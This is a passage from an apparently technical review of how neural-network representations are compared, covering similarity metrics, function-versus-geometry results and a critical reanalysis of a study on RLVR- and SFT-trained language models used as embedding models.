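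They also relate readouts to Procrustes distance. Scale K_X and K_Y so that the diagonal of each adds up to 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the correspondingly normalised activations, D² the average squared difference between the readouts' outputs, and R the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, which measures how many dimensions the difference fills. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

If P is small, D² must be small too, so similar shapes guarantee similar readouts on average. Whether similar readouts imply similar shapes depends on R. If D² is 0.02 and R is 2, P² lies between 0.01 and 0.20, out of a maximum of 2. If R is 50, the same D² allows P² to range from 0.27 to 1. Part of this contrast arises because D² can reach 2 when R is 2, but only 0.08 when R is 50. Still, many small differences can add up to a large difference in shape while hardly affecting the average readout.

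### Finer and coarser tasks

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, connect representation and function without starting from geometry. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if neither has any information about Y that the other lacks:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

where I is conditional mutual information. If this holds for a task, it also holds for any coarser task whose answer depends only on the answer to the original. For example, two networks with the same information about an animal's breed also have the same information about whether it is a cat or a dog.

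Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity as functional similarity on the finest possible task, reconstructing the input. Representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity on every task that the input determines. Functional similarity on one task does not imply representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about that task but discard different details that are irrelevant to it.

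This definition of representational similarity is much broader than similar geometry. Invertible transformations don't change mutual information, so X and its three altered versions in the table all count as the same. To account for how networks encode information, Almudévar and Ortega use "usable information", which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. In practice, they measure how much of the variance in each representation can be explained by the best permitted map from the other, and use the lower of the two shares as the similarity score. Allowing more maps can raise the score but never lower it. Pairs of layers therefore look more alike under affine maps than under rotations, and the difference may be due more to the choice of maps than to the networks.

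When predictors are restricted, the step from finer to coarser tasks also requires that merging the answers of any permitted readout gives another permitted readout. Linear readouts do not meet this condition. Suppose the finer task is to name the corner of the rectangle and the coarser task is to say whether the two coordinates have the same sign. A linear readout from X can score all four corners and pick the right one, but no linear readout from X can solve the coarser task. Adding a third unit equal to the product of the two signs gives a layer from which linear readouts can solve both tasks, so the two layers match on the finer task but not on the coarser one.

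Almudévar and Ortega tested these relations on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 form 20 broader groups, so the researchers could stitch the same layers for both a fine and a coarse task. Stitched networks nearly always kept at least as much of their accuracy on the coarse task as on the fine task, with rare exceptions among very similar pairs. As the representational score approached 1, so did the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low representational scores also stitched well.

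The first of these trends may depend on how classifiers distribute their variance. If the second unit of X were a tenth as large, a network without that unit would still have a representational score above 0.99 but would have lost the second coordinate's sign. Classifiers probably devote a large share of their variance to the classes they learn, which makes such cases rare on the original task. The experiments compared only supervised image classifiers, in pairs with the same broad type of architecture, so the trend may be weaker for tasks the networks did not train on.

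CKA and RSA closely tracked the representational score for maps that rotate and rescale, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91 in fully connected networks. SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards weak directions, reached only 0.65. Almudévar and Ortega treat these metrics as empirical proxies for usable information, since the correlation does not establish that the metrics and usable information are the same quantity.

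### From outputs to hidden geometry in linear networks

Knowing what a network outputs reveals less about its hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much it reveals in two-layer linear networks. With each input x written as a column, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is

ŷ = W₂h = W₂W₁x.

These networks can compute only linear functions, but their solutions are simple enough to describe completely. The training data constrain only the product W₂W₁, and only along directions in which the inputs vary. If an invertible linear transformation Q is applied to the hidden activations, the second layer can compensate, as any linear readout can, by using W₂Q⁻¹ instead of W₂.

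W₁ can also pass on features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ ignores them or cancels their effect, and it can respond in any way to input directions that never occur in the training data. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom with a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers.

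Two networks can also have the same hidden representation but compute different functions. Changing only W₂ gives a network a different function but leaves its hidden activations exactly as they were. Having the same function therefore doesn't imply having the same representation, or vice versa.

A preference for small weights can restore the link between function and geometry. Suppose a linear network with two hidden units has to reproduce the four points of X at its output. Its hidden layer can be X itself or the stretched version, but the two require weights of different sizes. Passing X through unchanged takes weights whose squares sum to 4 over both layers. Stretching the second unit by 4 and then undoing the stretch takes 1 + 16 + 1 + 1/16, or about 18. The minimum is 4, and only rotations and reflections of X reach it, so minimizing this sum determines the Gram matrix but leaves the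 axes arbitrary.

A different preference can select a different geometry. Minimising the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights changes the hidden points in the example from (±2, ±1) to (±1, ±0.71), up to rotation. This geometry is also unique, but its CKA with X is 0.98 instead of 1. Braun and colleagues prove that each preference gives a unique Gram matrix in every two-layer linear network wide enough to solve its task. In the hierarchy task, penalising large activations produced similarities that followed the hierarchy, while penalising large weights produced a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

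### Why the kind of noise matters

Noise can create such a preference, depending on where it enters the network. If random noise with variance σ² enters at the input, the expected loss rises by

½σ²‖W₂W₁‖².

Robustness to input noise depends only on the product of the weights, so inserting a matrix Q and its inverse between the layers doesn't change it. Robustness therefore favours some input-output functions over others but leaves the hidden geometry free. The same is true of accuracy on new data.

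Noise in the weights acts on each layer separately. If E₁ and E₂ are random changes to W₁ and W₂, the output changes by

E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x.

The first term grows with the hidden activations, the second grows with the readout weights, and the third does not depend on the original weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is lowest when the sum of the squared activations and squared readout weights is lowest. The same criterion gives the unique geometry (±1, ±0.71) in the example. Networks that must tolerate unreliable weights or synapses may therefore develop similar geometries, although their function alone would not require it.

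Braun and colleagues simulated how this freedom affects common comparisons by moving randomly through the solutions for a fixed function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably when they left the hidden layer free, but stayed constant among solutions with the smallest weights or the smallest activations. When one network had the smallest weights and the other the smallest activations, the scores stayed below 1 even if both networks computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one hidden layer from another depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks shared a function.

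Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different representational geometry. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image, although the output probabilities could change. Other alterations preserved the outputs exactly and also removed the task's structure from the Gram matrix. Some of the altered networks lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to their weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

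These constructions show what is possible but don't show what training usually produces. The original ReLU network started from small weights, and its geometry reflected the digit classes. Gradient descent often favours small weights even without an explicit penalty, so ordinary training may avoid most of the strange solutions.

### Three changes that leave a nonlinear network's function alone

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe this result for linear networks as a double dissociation between function and representation, and extend the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They start from the fact that the Gram matrix is a sum with one term per hidden unit,

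G = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ is column j of the activation matrix. They prove that a broad class of parameter symmetries changes the hidden layer in only three ways, or by reversing them.

| Change to the hidden layer | How the output stays the same | Effect on the Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | the new unit has no outgoing weight, or several new units cancel | adds new terms |
| Duplicate a feature | the copies share the original outgoing weight | counts the unit's term once per copy |
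| Scale a feature by α | the outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor | multiplies the unit's term by α² |

Theiss and colleagues illustrate the result with XOR, the task of deciding whether two binary inputs differ. Gradient descent found six solutions, each with two ReLU units, and these fell into two families. Both families gave the same answers on the four possible input pairs but different outputs at points between them, and their Gram matrices were nearly uncorrelated.

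A simple pair of networks shows how one can imitate the other's geometry. Code each binary input as 1 or −1. The first network computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|,

and the second computes

2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = 2 − |x₁ + x₂|.

On the four inputs, both networks output 2 when the two values differ and 0 when they match. At (0, 0), which is not one of the four, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. The CKA between their hidden layers is 0.20.

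If we copy the second network's two hidden units into the first, multiply the copies' incoming weights by 3, and set their outgoing weights to zero, the first network still computes |x₁ − x₂| for every input. But the CKA between its hidden layer and that of the second network, which computes a different function, rises from 0.20 to 0.99. The CKA between its enlarged and original hidden layers is only 0.30, even though both versions of the network compute the same function.

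Wider networks can include more such additions. For ReLU and similar activation functions, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible similarity scores with a fixed reference grows with width up to a limit that does not depend on the function. They measure similarity by correlating the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrices. If no input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed, the correlation with any reference geometry can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 such inputs, adding 4,949 units to the minimum required to compute the function is enough to guarantee this full range.

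This weakens the explanation that large networks become similar because harder tasks have fewer solutions. A harder task may constrain the function more tightly, but a larger network also has more ways to implement that function. Theiss and colleagues conclude that task difficulty cannot account for shared geometry without some constraint on the implementation.

Minimising the total squared weights also provides such a constraint. It removes added units that do not affect the output, because their weights would increase the total. Each remaining feature contributes to the Gram matrix in proportion to the size of its contribution to the function. The geometry is unique if the activation function and the features meet further conditions, as they do in all six XOR solutions. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their symmetries include every way to compute the same function, and their analysis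 does not cover changes that involve several hidden layers.

### Realised and decodable functions

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity, while Braun and colleagues found that networks with identical representations can have different functions. Both results are correct because the first concerns the functions that can be decoded from a representation, and the second concerns the function the network realises. Changing only the second layer's weights changes the realised function but leaves the hidden activations, and therefore the decodable functions, the same.

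The enlarged XOR network shows the reverse case. It realises the same function as before, but more functions can be decoded from its hidden layer. The original two hidden units both output 0 for (1, 1) and for (−1, −1), so no readout from them can tell these inputs apart. The two added units respond differently to the two inputs, so a new readout could distinguish them. Almudévar and Ortega would count the two hidden layers as functionally similar for XOR but not for identifying the input.

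A researcher who wants to know whether two networks will give the same answers should compare their outputs. Similar hidden layers are better evidence about what the networks could do with new readouts, though layers with a high similarity score can still differ in directions with little variance.

### When outputs do constrain the last hidden layer

Matching only the top answer leaves the representation very free, but matching every output probability can constrain the last hidden layer considerably. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that combine an input's representation f(x) with a vector g(y) for each possible output:

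p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)).

Ordinary classifiers and many language models have this form, with f(x) as the last hidden layer and g(y) as the output weights for a class or token.

The proof that equal probabilities constrain f has three steps:

1. Take two outputs a and b. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)), because the denominator cancels.
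2. If another model with f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, then f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)ᵀ(g′(a) − g′(b)).
3. If f has M dimensions, choose M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. The resulting M equations determine an invertible matrix A with f(x) = Af′(x) for every x.

The third step assumes the diversity condition, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs for an M-dimensional representation. A classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer cannot satisfy it, but a language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions usually can. The XOR construction also fails the condition, because a unit without outgoing weights adds a dimension that the output vectors do not span, so it does not contradict the theorem.

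Even when the condition holds, equal outputs guarantee equal linear readouts but not equal distances, so the result does not extend to the geometry level. For example, X and its stretched version could be the last hidden layers of two models that output identical probabilities, if the stretched model's output weights for the second unit were four times smaller.

### Nearly equal outputs

Trained models never match exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities does not imply that their representations are similar. They construct two models that each place a class's representations near its output vector, but arrange the classes differently,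 so that a class has different neighbours in each model. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become more certain of the same answers, so their probabilities converge, but their representations stay as different as before.

| Length of the output vectors | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

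The difference barely changes the divergence because the divergence weights each output by its probability. Suppose two models are almost certain that a photograph shows a cat, but one gives "truck" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. This adds about 0.000007 to the divergence. Yet the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, and the proof of linear equivalence relies on these logarithms.

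Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two CIFAR-10 classifiers whose last hidden layers they had restricted to two dimensions. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. The mean CCA correlation between the representations was 0.55, although the test losses were almost equal at 1.19 and 1.18. The models' output distributions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The comparison is good evidence that models with similar test losses can have different representations, but it does not show that this happens in practice when output distributions are nearly identical.

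The paper also proposes a distance between models' output distributions that does limit how much their representations differ. It compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across inputs and across outputs, so unlikely outputs count too. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only for ε below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768. The CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, so the bound didn't limit how dissimilar their representations could be. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks had both closer output distributions and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to guarantee this.

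*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) derives a related bound from the distance between logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. It also gives an example in the opposite direction, where rotating a model's representations and output vectors differently can leave the CCA score at 1 but produce very different probabilities. Similar last hidden layers therefore do not imply similar outputs unless the output weights also correspond.

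### Shared dynamics without shared geometry

Recurrent networks can have similar dynamics, which neither their geometry nor their outputs fully describe. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained many networks on three tasks. The geometry of their states varied considerably with the architecture and activation function, but the arrangement of their fixed points, the states at which a network stops changing, varied far less.

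Networks with different geometries seemed to share much of their method. In a task that required producing a sine wave, for example, they used essentially linear oscillations, and in a task that required adding up evidence, they used linear integration. A similarity score based on the shape of the activations would not have revealed this. Comparing outputs would not have revealed it either, because different methods can work equally well.

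The comparison of fixed points is fairly coarse. It records how they connect but ignores the exact distances between them, so it should vary less than full geometry for that reason alone. It also requires both networks to have the same number of fixed points, which was true of the vast majority of networks in these tasks but may not be in others. The methods also differed between architectures in the number of dimensions that networks used for integration.

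## A case at all three levels: fine-tuned language models turned into embedding models

Chan and colleagues developed HRSA to explain why language models with better reasoning did not make better text-embedding models, which search engines use to find passages close in meaning to a query. The study applies metrics from all three levels to the same pairs of models, so its results at one level can help check its conclusions about another.

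### The models and the null result

Developers commonly use two methods to train models to reason. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check, such as a check of the final answer to a maths problem.

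The main comparison is between three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-Math is a language model for mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the same model after SFT on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Nemotron is the distilled model after an unusually long run of RLVR. Qwen2.5-Math and the distilled model form the supervised pair, while the distilled model and Nemotron form the main RLVR pair. Chan and colleagues also compared six other RLVR models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each with its own base model.

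To turn a language model into an embedding model, they averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a text, then trained the whole network contrastively, so that related texts had similar vectors and unrelated texts did not. For a query q and a relevant passage p, the loss is

−ln( e^(s(q,p)/τ) / Σ_d e^(s(q,d)/τ) ),

where s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over the relevant passage, three deliberately difficult wrong passages, and the other passages in the batch. With their temperature τ of 0.02, a passage whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight. Every model trained on the same 1.6 million examples for 782 steps.

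Chan and colleagues tested the embedding models on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks, and BRIGHT, a set of searches in which finding the right passage requires reasoning. Averaged over three random seeds, the scores of embedding models that started from RLVR models differed from those of models that started from the base models by −0.19 to +0.67 points. For the supervised pair, the difference on the multilingual version of MTEB was −12.03 points, so contrastive training does not erase every difference between two starting models.

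The null result may have a simpler explanation than shared geometry. In *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*, Zhang, Bi and Guo (2025) suggest that reasoning models may do poorly at retrieval because they encode a text without writing out any intermediate steps. If RLVR mainly improves those steps, an embedding model would not benefit. Zhang and colleagues did not test their suggestion, because generating so much text would have been too expensive.

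### What Chan and colleagues found at each level

Most of the main comparisons used solutions to competition maths problems as inputs. Another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a long chain of reasoning for each of 57 problems, and Chan and colleagues kept the 32 solutions that an automatic judge marked correct. They ran these texts through both models in each pair and recorded the activations of every token at every layer.

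At the raw level, same-numbered units had much higher correlations in the RLVR pair than in the supervised pair. The inverse row entropy of the Procrustes map, which is 1 if each unit corresponds to a single unit in the other network, was 0.108 for the supervised pair and 0.161 for the RLVR pair. After contrastive training, these scores rose to 0.143 and 0.863.

At the geometry level, linear CKA fell in the supervised pair but stayed high in the RLVR pair, and contrastive training brought the RLVR pair even closer. Chan and colleagues present these scores as heat maps, but give numbers for the k-NN overlap, averaged over layers.

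| Pair | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, language models | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| Supervised, embedding models | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| RLVR, language models | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| RLVR, embedding models | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 |

To compare function, they fitted a linear probe to the base model's activations for AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and applied it unchanged to the reasoning model. The probe transferred better in the RLVR pair than in the supervised pair, and it also transferred well between the embedding models.

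Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves the global shape of the activations and the directions a linear readout needs. They also conclude that it permanently changes local neighbourhoods, and that prolonged RLVR makes the axes drift, though contrastive training can reverse this drift. They call this recovery "manifold realignment" and observed most of it in the first 200 training steps. They compare RLVR to finding better paths through an existing semantic landscape, and SFT to rebuilding the landscape.

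### Did the axes drift?

The main evidence for the claim about axes has a problem. Chan and colleagues describe the Procrustes map of the RLVR pair as "nearly a permutation matrix", but the map scores 0.161, while a permutation would score 1 and a random rotation, for models with 1,536 units, about 0.10. A score of 0.161 corresponds to spreading each row's squared weight evenly over about 470 units, compared with about 700 for the supervised pair and 740 for a random rotation. On this measure, the RLVR map is much closer to the supervised map than to a permutation.

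Elsewhere, the paper interprets the low score as evidence of drift. This fits the score better but conflicts with the paper's other results. Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The table gives the inverse row entropy for each reasoning model and its base model, before and after contrastive training. Dashes mark combinations the study does not report.

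| Reasoning model | Maths, before | Maths, after | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (SFT) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (SFT) | – | 0.49 | – | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 1.5B (prolonged RLVR) | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 0.5B (RLVR) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B (RLVR) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B-PSR (RLVR) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
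| Polaris 4B (RLVR) | 0.44 | – | 0.97 | – |
| Polaris 7B (RLVR) | 0.66 | – | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B after PPO (RLVR) | 0.63 | – | 0.99 | – |

Nemotron scores 0.16 on the maths solutions but 0.83 on the exam questions. If training had only rotated the axes of the residual stream, the rotation would be the same for every text, so both sets of inputs should reveal it. The difference suggests that Nemotron responds differently to reasoning text, or that 32 solutions do not determine the map well, because their many tokens are closely related within each solution. Small changes in many weak directions could also have made the map look random.

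The other levels also provide evidence against a large rotation. The AG News probe transferred well from the distilled model to Nemotron, and same-numbered units remained substantially more correlated than in the supervised pair. With a nearly random rotation, the transferred probe would perform close to chance and the correlations would be close to zero.

Studies of network weights make a large rotation even less plausible. To rotate the residual stream without changing the output, training would have to change nearly every weight in the matrices that read from it or write to it. For a random rotation, the norm of the change to a matrix would typically be about 1.4 times the norm of the matrix itself. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that between 68.5% and 96.0% of parameters stayed the same in the RL-tuned models it examined, compared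 with only 6–15% after SFT.

The claim that contrastive training restores the axes rests mainly on Nemotron. On the maths solutions, the other three RLVR pairs with scores at both stages became less aligned, with Qwen3-4B-PSR falling from 0.81 to 0.59. On MMLU-Pro, alignment increased most in the supervised pair, from 0.22 to 0.71, so this kind of recovery is not specific to RLVR.

Nothing obvious in the contrastive loss would cause such a recovery either. The loss depends only on cosine similarities between the final vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. AdamW, the optimiser Chan and colleagues used, treats each weight separately, but this would not make it undo a particular rotation. Contrastive training seems more likely to have changed how the two models respond to maths text, or how their activations vary, than to have rotated their axes back.

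### Is the local change permanent?

A k-NN overlap of 0.484 means that about half of each token's ten nearest neighbours are different after RLVR. The overlap is 0.474 after contrastive training, and Chan and colleagues interpret the lack of an increase as evidence of an "irreversible" reorganisation. They do not report the overlap between two embedding models that start from the same language model and differ only in their random seed, which is needed to judge this claim. A score of 0.474 would be close to the highest one could expect if that overlap were 0.50, but the case for a lasting difference would be much stronger if it were 0.90.

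*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes such a baseline in its study of unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of selected data from a trained model. Low CKA scores could have reflected ordinary variation between training runs, so the researchers retrained ten models independently and used the 45 pairs among them as a control. A similar control for HRSA would be to train several embedding models from the distilled model and measure the k-NN overlap between them on the same maths solutions.

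Without such a baseline, high CKA with a k-NN overlap near one half is hard to interpret, because a small change can produce it. Suppose one network places tokens in 1,000 tight, well-separated clusters of 21 each, such as repeated symbols in similar contexts, and differences within the clusters account for 1% of the variance in every direction. If another network keeps the clusters in place but shuffles the tokens within each one, CKA is still 0.98. The k-NN overlap at k = 10 falls to 0.5, because each token's ten nearest neighbours are now a random half of the other 20 tokens in its cluster.

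A change to this 1% could regroup reasoning steps in an important way, as Chan and colleagues suggest, or it could just disturb fine detail, as any further training would. The overlap does not distinguish between these possibilities because it measures how many neighbours change, not which tokens become neighbours. One could test their suggestion by labelling the steps in each solution and checking whether related steps move closer together after RLVR.

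Contrastive training is also a weak test of whether the change can be reversed. The loss acts on one averaged vector per text, while the k-NN overlap compares individual tokens at every layer. Training can therefore make the text vectors more alike without restoring the neighbours of individual tokens, such as an equals sign in a proof. The overlap fell slightly during training, as one might expect when two separate models adapt to a new task and the loss doesn't reward keeping the same token neighbourhoods.

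*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found much smaller changes to neighbourhoods. It compared fine-tuned models with their base model using a similarity score based on nearest neighbours. The score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, although both models were about equally accurate on the new task. These values are not directly comparable with HRSA's, because the metric, inputs and length of training differ. Both studies found that RL changed neighbourhoods less than SFT did, but the scores in *RL's Razor* give little sign that RL characteristically reorganises them.

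### The training method or the amount of change

The contrast between RLVR and SFT in the main experiment depends on one supervised pair, which differs from the RLVR pair in more than the training method. SFT taught a maths model to write long chains of reasoning, and RLVR then started from a model that could already do so. The maths solutions were also in a style that both models in the RLVR pair had learned but Qwen2.5-Math had not. This difference in familiarity may exaggerate the contrast on the maths solutions, but it cannot fully explain it, since the supervised pair also had a low inverse row entropy on MMLU-Pro.

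The Qwen3 0.6B pair, which Chan and colleagues also classify as supervised, suggests that results vary among SFT models. After contrastive training, its inverse row entropy was 0.49 on the maths solutions and 0.92 on MMLU-Pro. The maths score is not far below the 0.59 of Qwen3-4B-PSR, an RLVR model.

Zhang and colleagues provide a useful comparison for the 12-point drop on MTEB. They trained eight models, each with about 7 billion parameters, as retrievers and tested them on MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches. The score, mean reciprocal rank, is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top of the results. The general Qwen2.5 model scored 0.423 and its maths version scored 0.415. A larger version of the HRSA study's distilled model, which was built from that maths version, scored 0.413, so SFT on reasoning accounts for a difference of only 0.002. Before retrieval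 training, the larger distilled model did better than the maths version on six other text-retrieval datasets, averaging 0.283 against 0.253.

SFT on reasoning therefore does not always make a model a much worse starting point for embeddings. The results may differ because MS MARCO is in English while the MTEB score covers many languages, or because the models in the HRSA study were smaller. Zhang and colleagues did not test the null result, because none of their pairs differed only in RLVR.

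Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT and RL more directly by training the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths questions with each method. The SFT examples came from Qwen3-32B, once with its long "thinking" mode and once without, and the RL reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They then measured how far the average activation moved along the first two principal components, averaged over layers.

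| Training | Shift, maths | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Accuracy, non-reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

The base model's accuracy on the non-reasoning tasks was 45.7%, so accuracy rose after RL and fell after both kinds of SFT. The activations also moved least after RL, which supports HRSA's contrast between RL and SFT and does so with a better-matched pair of models. But this metric measures how far the cloud's centre moved, which CKA ignores because it centres the data first, so it does not test HRSA's claim about the cloud's shape. It also tracks the loss of ability poorly. On the non-reasoning tasks, RL and SFT with thinking shifted the activations by almost the same amount but led to very different accuracies. SFT without thinking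 shifted them three times as far as SFT with thinking but reduced accuracy less.

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT moved the weights much further than RL in every layer, even with the same questions. The paper suggests that SFT can erase what a model learned through RL because SFT makes larger updates, and that RL might erase what a model learned through SFT if RL's updates were the larger ones.

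*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, the groups of attention heads that perform a task. SFT and RL disrupted the original circuits about equally when models had adapted only a little to a new task, but SFT disrupted them much more than RL did once models had adapted strongly. A fair comparison of representations would therefore need to start from the same model and compare the resulting models at several matched levels of performance on the new task.

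Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the training method matters at all. They trained dozens of models with different settings and found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task predicted how much each model forgot. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language-model experiments and 96% in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The size and sparsity of the weight changes predicted forgetting less consistently.

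In the digit experiment, they could also calculate which correct labels would change the model's outputs least. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. When they used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, the new model learned and forgot about as much as the RL-trained model had. They conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution of outputs that a model learns, not on the algorithm. RL tends to stay close to the original model because it trains on answers that the model already produces.

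*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* complicates this account. Its RL model preserved more of its circuits and earlier abilities than its SFT model did, even though the RL model's outputs had diverged further from those of the original model. The paper says that its interpretation still needs testing on other models and tasks.

The source of the SFT examples also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that RL strengthens every successful strategy the base model already has, whereas SFT strengthens only those in the examples. In its experiments, SFT on examples from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably closer to the examples. The Qwen model trained by SFT did better than the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The SFT examples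 for HRSA's supervised pair came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model from a different family, so the pair may show an unusually strong effect of SFT.

None of these studies repeats the HRSA measurements on the same models. They support the narrower claim that RL, as developers usually apply it, changes a model less than SFT on another model's reasoning. To test whether RLVR itself affects representations differently from SFT, researchers could use HRSA to compare an RL-trained model with a counterpart trained by SFT on its outputs. If the training method matters, the neighbourhoods in these two models should differ more than those in two models trained by RL with different seeds.

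## How the choice of metric changes conclusions about which models are alike

The HRSA study applied several metrics to the same pairs of models but had no independent evidence of how similar those models were. Other researchers test metrics on models for which they have such evidence, known as a ground truth. Choosing a ground truth involves deciding what should count as similar, so different tests can favour different metrics.

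### Matching layers and tracking probes

In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, described earlier, the correct match for a layer is the layer at the same position in a network trained from different random weights. The table shows how often each metric gave the correct match in their small convolutional networks. PWCCA, like SVCCA, is a variant of CCA that reduces the influence of directions with little variance.

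| Metric | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

Each network had nine candidate layers, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The mean CCA correlation did much worse, which suggests a systematic error, possibly caused by differences in layer width. The first layers had 16,384 units, counting every channel at every image position, and the test used 50,000 images. Comparing any narrower layer with an unrelated random layer of 16,384 units would give a mean squared CCA correlation of about 16,384/50,000, or 0.33. With an unrelated layer of 2,304 units, the width of some later layers, it would be at most 0.05. CCA may therefore have matched many layers to the widest ones. This would fit its much better results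 on Transformers, where all layers had the same width.

To pass this test, a metric must be unaffected by differences between random initializations but sensitive to differences between successive layers. The test is closest to a geometry-level question. A function-level metric could reasonably fail it, because neighbouring layers may support almost the same readouts.

In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested metrics by function instead. According to *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), they were the first to judge metrics by differences in the performance of probes trained on the representations. The test covered CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance on the language model BERT and ResNet image classifiers, according to *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024). Ding and colleagues varied the random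 seed or deleted principal components, then checked whether the metrics responded to the changes that affected performance. Procrustes distance did well overall.

CKA and Procrustes analysis can give different results when components are deleted from a representation. Suppose, for example, that a layer has 10 principal components with a variance of 10 each and 90 with a variance of 1 each.

| Change to the layer | CKA with the original | Procrustes similarity |
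|---|---|---|
| Delete the 90 weak components | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Delete one strong component | 0.95 | 0.97 |

If a probe needs many of the weak components, Procrustes similarity better tracks the probe's loss of accuracy. If the label depends on the one strong component, the probe fails after the second change even though both similarity scores stay high. A metric that does not take the task into account cannot track accuracy in both cases.

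### Six tests and no overall winner

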